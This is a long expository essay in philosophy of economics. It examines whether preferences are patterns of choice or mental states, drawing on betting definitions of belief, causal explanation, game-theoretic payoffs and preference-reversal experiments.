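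Mongin (2018) considers the view that decision theory, like everyday psychology, cannot separate belief from desire empirically, and argues that decision theory escapes some of everyday psychology's limits. Savage's theory does not infer beliefs from choices alone, though it may seem to. Anyone who grants his assumption about prizes can calculate Nora's probabilities exactly, but that assumption is partly about what she values.

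### Defining belief by betting

Defining beliefs by behaviour first would solve the problem, if it could be done. The best-known attempt, associated with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, defines a degree of belief by the price at which a person would bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If Nora would buy it at any price below 60 cents and sell it at any price above, by definition she believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain.

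The definition is operational, much like the behavioural view of preference, and it has a similar flaw. Suppose a dollar is worth three times as much to Nora if it rains, because she will need cash for a taxi, and she gives rain a probability of 1/3. The ticket then has an expected utility of 1/3 × 3 = 1. A dollar she keeps whatever the weather has an expected utility of 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/3. A fair price for the ticket is therefore 1 ÷ 5/3 of a dollar, or 60 cents. She bets exactly like someone who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and values money equally in all weathers.

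The price can be misleading in other ways. People who enjoy gambling may pay too much, and people who disapprove of it may refuse to bet on anything. Some beliefs can't be tested by a bet without changing them, such as the belief that one will make no bets today.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek made a more basic objection in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagined a Zen monk who is more confident of some of his beliefs about the mountains around him than of others, but is indifferent to everything that might happen. No bet appeals to him more than any other, so his bets would not reveal what he believes. Because such a monk seems possible, Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should not define degrees of belief in terms of preferences at all.

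A defender of the betting definition could say that the monk's beliefs consist in how he would bet if he cared about money. But making him care about money would change him a great deal, and might change some of his beliefs too. We want to know how he would bet with the beliefs he has now, and we can't say that without already knowing what they are.

The monk is an extreme case, and bets could still measure the beliefs of ordinary people even if he existed. The objection is only to defining belief by this measurement. Guala describes a circle that faces anyone who wants to define both belief and preference by behaviour. They need to know what agents believe before deriving preferences from choices, and what agents prefer before deriving beliefs.

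### What else was on the menu

Reasons matter as well as beliefs. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory treats consistency as a property of choice itself, without reference to motivation. On this theory, Anna was inconsistent because of what she bought at what prices, whatever her reasons.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen denied that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. Statements can contradict each other, but taking an apple on one occasion and leaving it on another is not a contradiction. Erna, a dinner guest, leaves the last apple but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices violate the usual conditions on choice, but they make sense once we know she is being polite.

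Luce and Raiffa had described a similar reversal that depends on belief. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak. He would order steak in a good restaurant, but he doesn't trust this one, so he asks for salmon. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The man hates both, but he changes his order to steak because he thinks a restaurant that serves such things probably has a good cook.

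Both people change their choice between two options when a third becomes available. The longer menu gives the man in the restaurant evidence about the steak, while the additional fruit changes what taking the apple would mean for Erna. Knowing this, we could predict that he would order steak if a friend told him the cook was excellent, even if nobody mentioned snails. We could also predict that Erna would take the apple if her host brought more from the kitchen. Neither prediction follows from the fact that they reversed their choices, since a third person might reverse hers because long menus confuse her.

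The difficulty can also arise when the menu stays the same. Thoma describes a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, and whose flatmate tries to work out her preferences from what he sees in the kitchen. He can rule out indifference between coffee and tea, because he knows that she would have stuck with each day's drink even if he had misplaced it and she had to look for it. This is like Savage's test with the cent. He could still say that her preferences changed overnight, or that she acted against them on one of the two mornings.

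Otherwise he has to describe her options more finely. He can't just list "drinks coffee" and then add "drinks coffee before a meeting" as a special case, because the standard theories require outcomes that exclude one another. Thoma notes that economists face the same problem even with choices between apples and oranges. If they don't include the time of year and what else people are buying, the choices will look inconsistent when the season or the price of other goods changes.

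Finer descriptions make choices look more consistent, but they also make consistency easier to achieve. If the flatmate describes each cup of coffee in enough detail, no option ever comes up twice, and the woman's choices can't conflict with one another. Like Ben's purchases, they would satisfy the weak axiom without ever testing it. A useful description has to include what matters to her and leave out the rest.

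### Describing options as the agent sees them

Thoma accepts much of this but thinks that it leaves the behavioural view intact. All that the critics have established, she argues, is that its defenders need a "limited mentalism" about the options. They should describe the options using the agent's beliefs, which are mental states, but needn't change what they say about preference. Beck reports her two conditions on a description:

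- It should be consistent with what the agent believes about the nature and consequences of the actions open to her, provided that these beliefs are consistent with each other.
- It should include any feature of the situation that the agent perceives and that affects her choices, in the sense that she would sometimes choose differently depending on whether she believed it was present.

By the first condition, Sam chose to eat a spoonful of avocado, so that is the preference her behaviour reveals. Tony's options did not include Pizza Vesuvio, so his choice of Pizza Bella Napoli did not reveal a preference for it over Pizza Vesuvio. By the second condition, Erna's choice has to be described as leaving the last apple rather than just an apple, and the coffee drinker's options have to mention her meeting.

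Guala had already considered adding beliefs to the circumstances of a choice. He thought this sensible and scientifically correct, but said it defeats the behaviourist's purpose because it uses the kind of concept she wanted to eliminate. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants an economics without psychology. But Thoma only wants to avoid saying what motivates people, and one can know what somebody believes about her options without knowing what moves her to choose one.

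Thoma also extends the behavioural interpretation to the utilities and probabilities in economists' models. On this reading, the two explanations of Nora's bet could be equally good ways of writing down the same pattern, like the different numberings of Jill's foods. This position is consistent, but most people would think there is a fact about whether Nora expects rain. The two explanations also lead us to expect different choices if she comes to believe that the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Thoma can include those choices in the pattern, but she would have to mention the belief to say which choices they are.

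Beck objects to the second condition, which requires a description to include the features that would change the agent's choice and leave out the others. The obvious reason for selecting those features is that the agent's preferences respond to them. Beck compares Thoma's proposal with one by Roberto Fumagalli, who would include a feature only if the agent's preferences can be shown to track it. If the two proposals always select the same features, economists who follow Thoma have to look for the same information as those who follow Fumagalli. Beck argues that they are therefore using information about motives under another name.

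Thoma has a reasonable reply to this. A cook can discover that sugar dissolves faster in hot water without knowing why, and an economist can change the number of apples and discover that this affects what Erna does. Erna's manners may explain the result, but the economist doesn't need to know about them to obtain it. Beck shows that the second condition needs an explanation and that motives are the natural one, but it doesn't follow that one must know the motives before applying the condition.

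The second condition may have a worse problem, because it counts too many differences between options. The stamp collector perceives which stamp she would be giving up, and this affects what she takes. Read literally, the condition requires the descriptions of her options to include that stamp, and then her preferences are no longer circular. Broome would exclude the difference because it gives her no reason to choose differently, but Thoma can't say this without bringing reasons back in. Thoma could say that economists should prefer descriptions that help them predict new choices, and that a description which fits every possible choice can't help them do this. This is good advice, but it makes the right description, and therefore what an agent prefers, depend partly on what economists find useful.

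Hausman objects that on Thoma's proposal nobody can observe what people choose. We can no longer say that Tony and Vincent made the same choice, because Vincent chose to eat at Pizza Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Pizza Vesuvio, and Tony chose to eat there when, as far as he knew, he could not. An onlooker would see no difference. Hausman adds that economists who work out what people believe will implicitly rely on assumptions about what those people want, in the mental sense that the behavioural view avoids. He allows that Thoma could reply that explaining how we attribute beliefs isn't the economist's job.

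That reply protects the claim that preferences are patterns of choice, but it requires more evidence than Samuelson's test, which needed only a record of prices and quantities. On Thoma's version, an economist must learn what Tony thought about Pizza Vesuvio before knowing which choice to record, and would probably ask him. If Tony's word is good evidence that he thought the restaurant was closed, it is hard to see why it isn't also evidence that he would rather have gone there. Thoma could accept both kinds of testimony, since her view is about what preferences are and doesn't restrict the evidence for them. But then the behavioural view no longer has a special claim to rest on what people can observe.

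### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute depends on whether we can find out what agents believe without assuming anything about what they want. Sometimes we nearly can. If someone switched the labels on two jars and Sam read the switched label, we know why she thought the wasabi was avocado. But we still assume that she was paying attention and, if we ask her, that she wants to tell the truth. If such assumptions can always be checked separately, Thoma can treat beliefs as given and define preferences by choices. But if every check depends on further assumptions about what Sam wants, evidence about her beliefs is always partly evidence about her preferences. It is then hard to justify treating beliefs as mental states and preferences as mere patterns.

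The disagreement between Thoma and Beck depends on whether anything affects people's choices without affecting their preferences. Suppose the shopper always takes the tin of soup on the left, although she doesn't care where a tin stands and would take the other one to save a cent. Thoma's second condition requires the description to include the position, at least if the shopper notices it. Fumagalli's proposal leaves the position out if her preferences don't depend on it. The two proposals would then differ in more than wording, contrary to what Beck suspects. But the example would also count against the behavioural view, because the shopper would reliably take one tin over another without preferring it.

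A defender of that view can say that she does prefer tins on the left, by less than a cent. Her choices fit this claim, so they won't refute it. To refute it, one would need other evidence that she values the two tins equally and that something else, such as the way she reaches for the shelf, makes her take the one on the left.

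## Whether preferences explain choices, including preferences over outcomes nobody can choose

"Because she preferred it" would ordinarily explain why the shopper took the tin on the left. On the behavioural view it may explain nothing, because if preferring the tin just consists in taking it, the answer only repeats that she took it.

Vredenburgh distinguishes two objections. One is that the explanation is circular. The other is that a scientific theory should, all else equal, identify causes, and a pattern of choice seems unable to cause the choices that make it up. Beck adds that economists often cite preferences as causes, so the behavioural view does not seem to fit their practice.

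Some defenders accept all this. Vredenburgh's *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023) quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore on what he calls the "Causal Utility Fallacy". Luce and Raiffa had warned against saying that people prefer an option because its utility is higher. Binmore goes further and denies that people choose an option because they prefer it. In his view, their choosing it is our reason for saying that they prefer it, and the theory is meant to forecast. Clarke's *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* defends a similar view, that preferences are shorthand descriptions of choices, and argues that one can hold it without the more doubtful doctrines economists have often attached to it. This position is consistent, but a theory that both predicts and explains is better than one that only predicts, so other defenders have tried to show that patterns of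 choice can explain after all.

### One ranking, many choices

In 2020 Vredenburgh argued that both objections rest on the wrong account of explanation. On the unificationist account, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher developed, we explain facts by showing that many of them follow from a few patterns of reasoning. A ranking of twenty foods fits on twenty lines, yet together with the rule that Jill takes the highest-ranked food available, it yields her choice from each of the million or so possible menus of those foods. When she takes a banana, the ranking explains that choice by connecting it with all the others.

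Kitcher excluded circular explanations from this account by requiring a good pattern to be stringent as well as unifying. "She took the banana, therefore she took the banana" has a form that fits every fact, so it is as unifying as a pattern can be, but it excludes nothing. Jill's ranking does exclude something, since it would be wrong if she took an apple when she could have had a banana.

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about laws of nature. David Lewis held that the laws are the regularities in the summary of events that best balances simplicity and strength. Dorst's *Humean Laws, Explanatory Circularity, and the Aim of Scientific Explanation* describes the common objection that laws of this kind can't explain what happens. Anyone who thinks they can explain it should probably also accept that patterns of choice can explain individual choices.

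If Lewis was right, nothing lies behind the most basic regularities, so a good summary is the best explanation of them we could have. But something in Jill's brain does lie behind her taking the banana. Even if a formula summarised centuries of high tides, most people would still want to know how the Moon causes them. A unificationist can reply that explaining tides by the Moon's gravity is better because it unifies more, connecting the tides with the orbits of planets. By that standard, though, a psychological theory that covered both Jill's choices and her disappointment about the bread would be better than a ranking that covered only her choices.

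### Changing one choice and not the other

The other defence keeps the idea that explanations give causes but adopts a liberal account of what a cause is. According to interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward has worked out in most detail, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must change X directly and cut X off from whatever would normally determine it.

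One choice can obviously cause another in this sense. Beck's example is that he lights a match-like lighter at the stove only because he has chosen to turn on the gas. A defender of the behavioural view needs more than this, because economists think that preferences depend on one another in systematic ways. Expected utility theory, for instance, includes the independence axiom:

L ≽ L′ if and only if pL + (1 − p)L″ ≽ pL′ + (1 − p)L″.

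Here pL + (1 − p)L″ is a gamble that gives L with probability p and L″ otherwise. Suppose Iris prefers coffee to tea. Consider two tickets, one that gives her coffee if a coin lands heads and one that gives her tea if it lands heads. Both give nothing for tails. By the axiom, she prefers the coffee ticket. Hausman thinks her preference between the drinks determines her preference between the tickets. If preferences are choices, this has to mean that choosing coffee causes her to choose the coffee ticket.

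Beck tests this by asking what would happen if we changed only the first choice. Iris might reach for the coffee and find herself holding the tea, like the lemonade vendor Beck mentions from the Marx Brothers' film *Duck Soup*, who keeps reaching for his own hat and ending up with another one. Whatever normally produces her choices, which Beck calls the black box, stays the same. The table shows what she would then do about the tickets, on three views of what causes that second choice.

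| What causes the choice of ticket | What Iris does after someone forces her to take tea |
|---|---|
| Only the black box | She takes the coffee ticket, as before |
| The black box and the first choice | The black box leads her to the coffee ticket and the first choice leads her to the tea ticket |
| Only the first choice | She takes the tea ticket |

The second view leads to a contradiction if each cause is enough to determine her choice. The third avoids the contradiction only by denying that anything inside Iris affects which ticket she takes, and nobody believes that. Beck therefore accepts the first view. Iris's two choices go together because they have a common source, and to change both we would have to change that source.

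This argument works well against anyone who identifies a preference with a single choice, but less well against Thoma, who includes counterfactual choices in the pattern. Swapping the cups doesn't change what Iris would choose if nobody interfered, so on Thoma's version she still prefers coffee. To change her preference, we would have to change the whole pattern, and presumably we could do that only by changing its source.

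Beck considers a reply of this kind, on which intervening on a choice automatically intervenes on the black box too. He asks how the behavioural view would then differ from functionalism. The question is fair, but a defender who accepts Clarke's argument that functionalism reduces to claims about inputs and outputs can ask in return how functionalism differs from the behavioural view.

Another option is to say that circumstances cause choices. On this view, to say that Tony prefers something is to say that he chooses it in certain circumstances, and changing the circumstances changes what he does. Beck allows this but thinks it obscures how we learn about preferences. Tony and Vince both give nothing to the Christmas fair, but Tony does so only because he expects nobody else to give. Unlike Vince, he regrets that there will be no fair. Even before anyone has contributed, his regret is evidence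 that he would contribute if others did. This is easy to explain if his regret and his choices come from the same attitude. Defenders of the behavioural view can use the regret as evidence too, but they have no equally obvious reason to trust it.

### Dogs, cats and neighbourhoods

In a later paper, Vredenburgh argues that patterns of choice can be causes, using a model of segregation that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal has a threshold, the smallest share of its own kind that it will accept among its neighbours. A dog with eight neighbours and a threshold of 40 per cent stays if four of them are dogs. If only three are, it moves to the nearest empty cell that meets its threshold. When the groups are about the same size and every animal has the same threshold, the grid ends up segregated if the threshold is above a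 third and randomly mixed if it is below.

The threshold is a rule about when to move. Changing the threshold changes where everyone ends up living, so by the interventionist standard it helps cause segregation. Real people might follow such a rule because they are racist, or because they like a mixed neighbourhood as long as 40 per cent of the people in it resemble them. Vredenburgh thinks that when many motives would lead to the same moves, an explanation that mentions only the rule is better, because it leaves out details that make no difference.

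She grants that psychology often explains a single choice better, partly because a person's reasons also help to explain what that person does when new options appear. This is a large concession, since the original objection was about single choices like Jill's. But the rule still has content when applied to a single choice. If we say that a dog moved because only three of its eight neighbours were dogs, we have identified what made the difference, and we could have been wrong.

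A functionalist will say that a disposition which many motives can realise is itself a mental state, though a coarse one. Vredenburgh replies that functionalists attribute minds too freely, and that some dispositions belong partly to the environment. She borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant that takes a winding route home across a beach. The route is complicated because the beach is uneven, so we can explain most of it without knowing much about the ant. That seems right about the route, but we still have to assume that the ant is trying to get home, and this aim is the part of the explanation that most resembles a preference.

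### Narrowing down the causes

Grune (2004), in *Rational causes The concept of preference in the social sciences*, treats preferences as causally relevant to behaviour, though they do not themselves produce it. Preferences explain behaviour through what Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit called a program explanation, which cites a higher-level state that makes it very likely that some lower-level event or other will bring about the effect. For example, when boiling water cracks a sealed flask, particular molecules break the glass, but if they had missed, others would almost certainly have done the same. Citing the boiling narrows down what could have happened.

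Beck uses the idea to answer Thoma, who thinks that if a preference is just whatever makes the coffee drinker choose as she does, mentioning it explains nothing. For a single cup of coffee he more or less agrees, and he thinks economists will always explain single choices less well than psychologists. Economists do better with large sets of choices. When she drinks coffee on Monday, she might be following a fixed habit, copying her flatmate, or responding to what lies ahead that day. If she switches to tea before every important meeting, whatever her flatmate is drinking, we can rule out fixed habit and copying. A utility function that fits hundreds of her choices rules out many more explanations.

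Beck says the behavioural view can't offer explanations like this, because on that view preferences refer to choices and not to anything that produces them. That may not follow. The fact that she would switch to tea before any important meeting rules out the same mechanisms whether we call it a preference or only evidence of one. The remaining dispute is over whether the preference itself helped cause the choice. The temperature of the water helped crack the flask, and we have good reason to think so because temperature has other effects, such as the reading on a thermometer. To make the same case for preferences, a mentalist would need to find effects they have besides the choices they are supposed to explain.

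### Whether total evaluations explain any more

Mentalists have a version of the same problem. Hausman treats preferences as total evaluations, which include everything that sways the agent. So if Jill knew what was on the shelf and took the banana, she can't have preferred the apple. Beck points out that this makes it almost true by definition that people choose what they prefer. "She took it because she preferred it" is not circular, since her evaluation is distinct from her taking the banana, but we could have given the same explanation whatever she took.

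Hausman's answer is that the theory has content because economists derive preferences among acts from beliefs and from preferences among outcomes.

Franz's case shows how this helps. With the utilities given earlier, staying in the office is worth 10p and going to Starbucks is worth 8, where p is his probability that the office coffee machine works. He should therefore go out when p is below 0.8 and stay when it is above. If he goes out when he is 95 per cent sure that the machine works, something in the model is wrong. Hausman could add that Franz enjoys the walk, and any ranking can be adjusted like this to fit one unexpected choice. But if Franz goes partly for the walk, he should be less keen on Starbucks if it opens a branch next door.

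That is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't yet favour mentalism. Someone could offer Franz his three outcomes directly, along with some gambles between them, and a defender of the behavioural view could infer his utilities from his choices and do the same arithmetic. Hausman's view has an advantage only if the derivation requires preferences among outcomes that the agent can't choose between.

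### A game with two moves

Games have many outcomes like this. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) gives a small example, to which we add a story. Mira and her brother Leo are going away for the weekend. Mira books either a cottage by the sea or a flat in the city, and once they are there, Leo decides what they do.

| Mira books | Leo picks | Mira's payoff | Leo's payoff |
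|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | Sailing | 2 | 4 |
| Cottage | Fishing | 0 | 3 |
| Flat | Museum | 3 | 2 |
| Flat | Football | 0 | 3 |

Mira can work out her best move by starting from Leo's, a method that game theorists call backward induction. He would pick sailing at the cottage, because 4 is more than 3, and football in the city, because 3 is more than 2. So she compares sailing, worth 2 to her, with football, worth 0, and books the cottage. If football were worth 2.5 to her, she would book the flat. Her best move depends on how she ranks two outcomes that only Leo can select.

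Mira's favourite outcome is the museum, but she books the cottage and goes sailing because Leo would choose football if they went to the city. Her booking doesn't show that she prefers sailing to the museum, since she would have made it even if she hated museums. We can't learn enough from Leo's choices either, because he picks sailing over fishing at the cottage but never has to choose between the museum and football.

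An observer could learn more by changing what Mira expects. If she came to believe that Leo now liked museums, she would book the flat, which would show that she ranks the museum above sailing. But the observer has to know what she believes, as with Tony and the two restaurants.

Hausman concludes that if people had preferences only among things they could choose, nobody could define a game like this one, because a game has to include each player's ranking of all its outcomes.

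### Binmore's one-person choices

Binmore answers by fixing the payoffs before the game begins. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as Dana's game. Adam and Eve each play Dove (cooperate) or Hawk (defect). These are Adam's payoffs.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3 | 1 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4 | 2 |

To get at least the order of these numbers within each column, Binmore turns the game into two decisions that Adam makes alone. He first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had played Dove. If the answer is Hawk, Hawk gets the higher number in the first column. He fills in the second column by asking what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had played Hawk. Since Adam would play Hawk in both cases, Binmore argues that if he is consistent he will play Hawk whatever he guesses about Eve, so if he plays Dove, we wrote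 down the wrong game.

Lehtinen agrees that Adam should play Hawk, which gives him 1 more than Dove whatever Eve does, but denies that this follows from how Binmore defined the payoffs. In the game Adam does not know what Eve has done, so Binmore's two questions are about situations he never faces. If such situations count, we might as well ask whether Adam would choose the outcome where both play Dove over the one where both play Hawk. He would, since it gives him 3 rather than 2, but nobody thinks this shows that he will play Dove.

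Binmore could say that the first two questions matter and the third doesn't because Adam controls his own move and not Eve's. That is surely the right reason, but it is about how to play, and the list of what Adam would choose alone doesn't include it. So Lehtinen seems to be right that one needs a solution concept as well as payoffs. This is easier to see in Mira's game, where the rule was backward induction. Binmore doubts that backward induction is always rational, and he has objected to treating it as a tautology, because one could then make any behaviour fit by filling in the payoffs afterwards.

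We can still define the payoffs by counterfactual choices. We could say that the museum gets Mira's highest number because she would pick it if Leo let her decide. Lehtinen finds this acceptable, but says it gives us no new way to find out anyone's payoffs. Game theorists rarely measure payoffs before analysing a game. They usually write some down, and Binmore says openly that he assumes someone has already discovered the players' preferences. Lehtinen quotes Hausman's complaint that anyone who moves from actual choices to hypothetical ones "has abandoned the empiricist ideal" of relying only on what we can observe.

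This is a serious criticism of Samuelson's original project. It matters less to Thoma, who wants to avoid claims about how people make decisions and already relies on counterfactual choices. A bigger worry for Thoma is that a counterfactual choice may not always be between the same outcomes.

### Proposals and elections

Mira's case is easy in this respect, because Leo could let her decide without changing what the museum option is. Hausman has a harder example, which Lehtinen retells. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or not. His payoff is 2 if he says nothing, 3 if he proposes and she accepts, and 1 if he proposes and she refuses. If q is the probability that she will accept, his expected payoff from proposing is 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1, so he should propose if q is more than a half.

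Darcy's decision whether to propose to Elizabeth depends on how much better her acceptance would be than her refusal, but he can't choose between those outcomes. Lehtinen thinks he couldn't do so even in principle, because the answer is Elizabeth's to give. If someone gave Darcy the power to pick her answer, he would be choosing whether to make her say yes, and a decent man might consider forcing her much worse than being refused.

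Elections raise the same difficulty. Suppose Hannah's utilities are 10 if Ash becomes president, 7 for Birch and 0 for Cole. She thinks her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of turning a Cole victory into an Ash victory, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning it into a Birch victory. She is sure the race won't come down to Ash and Birch. Voting for Ash therefore adds 10 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.000001, to her expected utility, and voting for Birch adds 7 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00007. She votes for Birch, as she would if Birch were her favourite.

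On the counterfactual account, Hannah prefers Ash because she would pick Ash if the decision were hers alone. But she may think that no one person should pick the president, and refuse. She wants Ash to win the election, and she can't bring that about by appointing Ash.

Defenders of the behavioural view can do better by looking at choices that affect the odds of an outcome without settling it. Hannah might give $50 to Ash's campaign rather than Birch's, and Darcy might go to some trouble to make Elizabeth like him. If we know what Hannah and Darcy expect these choices to achieve, we can infer a good deal about how they rank the outcomes.

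They don't cover everything, however. Suppose officials finished the count overnight and Hannah has not yet heard the result. She still hopes that Ash won, though nothing she does now can affect the result. A defender of the behavioural view can say that she would have helped Ash if she had still been able to. That is probably true, but the obvious reason to believe it is that she wants Ash to have won. On the behavioural view, her wanting this has to consist in what she would have done, so it can't also explain why she would have done it.

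### What could decide between the views

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an explanation, which no experiment will settle. If an explanation only has to unify many choices, then patterns of choice explain the individual choices that fit them. But if it has to identify a cause, defenders of the behavioural view need something like Vredenburgh's argument that a disposition can be a cause.

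Experiments with games are of limited help here. If people don't play as the theory predicts, either the payoffs or the solution concept is wrong, or the players aren't rational. Lehtinen points out that an experimenter can measure the payoffs by assuming the solution concept, but can't then use the same experiment to test that concept. According to Binmore, about half of inexperienced players cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. This could be because they care about the other player, or because they are unconsciously following a norm that suits people who meet repeatedly. Binmore favours the second explanation because players change their behaviour as they gain experience, which a fixed concern for others wouldn't predict. Lehtinen replies that the second explanation is just as psychological as the first.

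A better test would look for effects of a preference other than the choice it is supposed to explain. Suppose Leo takes Mira to a few football matches and she begins to enjoy them. Suppose also that she is now sorry when rain stops a match, and that the next time they go away she books the flat, still expecting Leo to pick football. If merely making her book the flat once would have changed neither her feelings nor her later bookings, the feelings and the bookings probably have a common source, as Beck thinks Iris's two choices do. But if people's feelings about outcomes that others control had little to do with what they choose themselves, mentalists would have much less reason to say that one evaluation lies behind both.

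## Evidence on valuation in human and animal choice

If a single evaluation underlies many of a person's choices, it should also appear when we ask about the same options in another way, such as by asking what each is worth. Psychologists began testing this with gambles around 1970 and found that people often choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, a pattern called preference reversal.

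### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

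In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They did not play any of the bets. A student who thinks the safer bet is better should ask more for it, but 127 of the students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The table shows how common each combination of answers was.

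| | Higher price on the safer bet | Higher price on the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless mistakes could explain this. Suppose that a proportion p of the students' true preferences are for the safer bet, and that students give the wrong answer at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Call the proportions in the top row a and b, and those in the bottom row c and d. The error rates then cancel out of the left-hand side of

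(ad − bc) ÷ (a + d − b − c) = p(1 − p).

The right-hand side is never more than 0.25, but the students' answers make the left-hand side about 0.29. At p = 0.5, the nearest possible case, the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common, but one was about fourteen times as common as the other.

Another experiment gave 14 students strong reasons to take care. They chose three times from each pair, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They also named a selling price for each bet, and the experimenter spun the wheel to get an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise played it. Under this rule, students did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to them, because a higher price could only lose them sales they would have wanted. Eleven of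 the 14 still reversed at least once.

The experimenter then tried to get those eleven to change an answer. Six did after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing how someone could use their answers to keep taking money from them. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had three times chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the riskier bet at between 500 and 650 points and the safer one at 400 every time, although 400 was the most it could pay. This fits their explanation that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

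Another experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. When the riskier bet's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, more students priced the riskier bet higher, but the number who chose it did not increase. When the riskier bet could lose more than the safer one, more students chose the safer bet, but their prices did not change.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They designed new experiments to avoid these flaws, but the reversals persisted. Grether and Plott wrote that this suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". More recently, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet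 price the riskier one* reported the same pattern in four language models.

Other economists eventually got rid of preference reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It is unclear whether the traders discovered what they had preferred all along or just learned to make their answers match.

### One preference, two, or none until someone asks

Slovic compares choosing to putting two objects on a pan balance, and pricing to weighing each object separately on a scale. For weight, the two procedures give the same order. Bridgman thought such agreement was the only reason to use one name for what two procedures measure. Since choosing and pricing often give different orders, a strict operationalist should say that the students had two preferences, a choice-preference for the safer bet and a price-preference for the riskier one, and that these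 conflict no more than a person's height and weight do.

This avoids the inconsistency, but selling prices produced more reversals than buying prices, and ratings of a bet's attractiveness differ from both, so each would need its own concept of preference. This approach also doesn't explain why nine of the eleven students interviewed changed their answers when someone pointed out the conflict. They presumably did so because they took both answers to be about the same thing.

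The behavioural view doesn't have to follow operationalism here, but it faces a related problem. Naming a price under the roulette rule is also a choice, because it commits the student to selling the bet at some offers and playing it at others. If preference is a pattern of choice, the view's defenders need to explain which of the two choices belongs to the pattern.

A 1990 experiment by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman gives some support to defenders of the behavioural view. Suppose someone chooses the safer of two bets, but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $6. We then offer her a choice between $5 and each bet. If she prefers the riskier bet to $5, and $5 to the safer bet, her choices are circular. If she takes the $5 both times, her choices are consistent and she has asked too much for the riskier bet. Only 10 per cent of such reversals were circular, and overpricing the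 riskier bet accounted for nearly two-thirds. Defenders could therefore treat direct choices as the pattern and prices as a poor guide to it.

Slovic warns, however, that calling a price too high in this sense doesn't mean that the choice reveals a person's true preference. In another experiment, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Choosing may have led people to rely on whatever seemed most important, and filling in a figure may have forced them to consider costs. It isn't obvious which group showed its true preferences.

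Slovic argues that people facing complex or unfamiliar options often have no ranking to report, and construct a preference when asked for one. He quotes Tversky and Richard Thaler's story of three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The students' explanations fit the third umpire's view best. One student said that choosing and bidding "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

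If Slovic is right, the students had no stored ranking of the bets for both procedures to measure. This counts against Hausman's conditions of context independence and stability, at least for gambles like these. But a student who starts at 1,600 points and works downwards is still evaluating the bet. The result determines the price he names, so a preference can cause an action even when the person constructed it only seconds earlier.

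### Could it be noise after all?

The simplest alternative is that people have one stable preference and that choosing and valuing both measure it badly. Lichtenstein and Slovic's test seemed to exclude this, but it assumed that everyone makes mistakes at the same rates. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They suppose that each person has a fixed preference and that random errors push answers up as often as down. Each person will then answer in line with that preference more than half the time in both procedures.

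| | Share of people | Chance of choosing the safer bet | Chance of valuing the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the safer bet | 70% | 90% | 55% |
| Prefer the riskier bet | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 75% | 40% |

Most people here choose the safer bet and most value the riskier one higher, even though nobody's preference changes. If each person's errors in the two tasks are independent, about 40 per cent will do both, and only about 5 per cent will choose the riskier bet but value the safer one higher. So even a very lopsided pattern of reversals can be consistent with stable preferences.

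O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to another 424 in which the same people both made choices and gave valuations. Even with stricter assumptions about errors, 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences.

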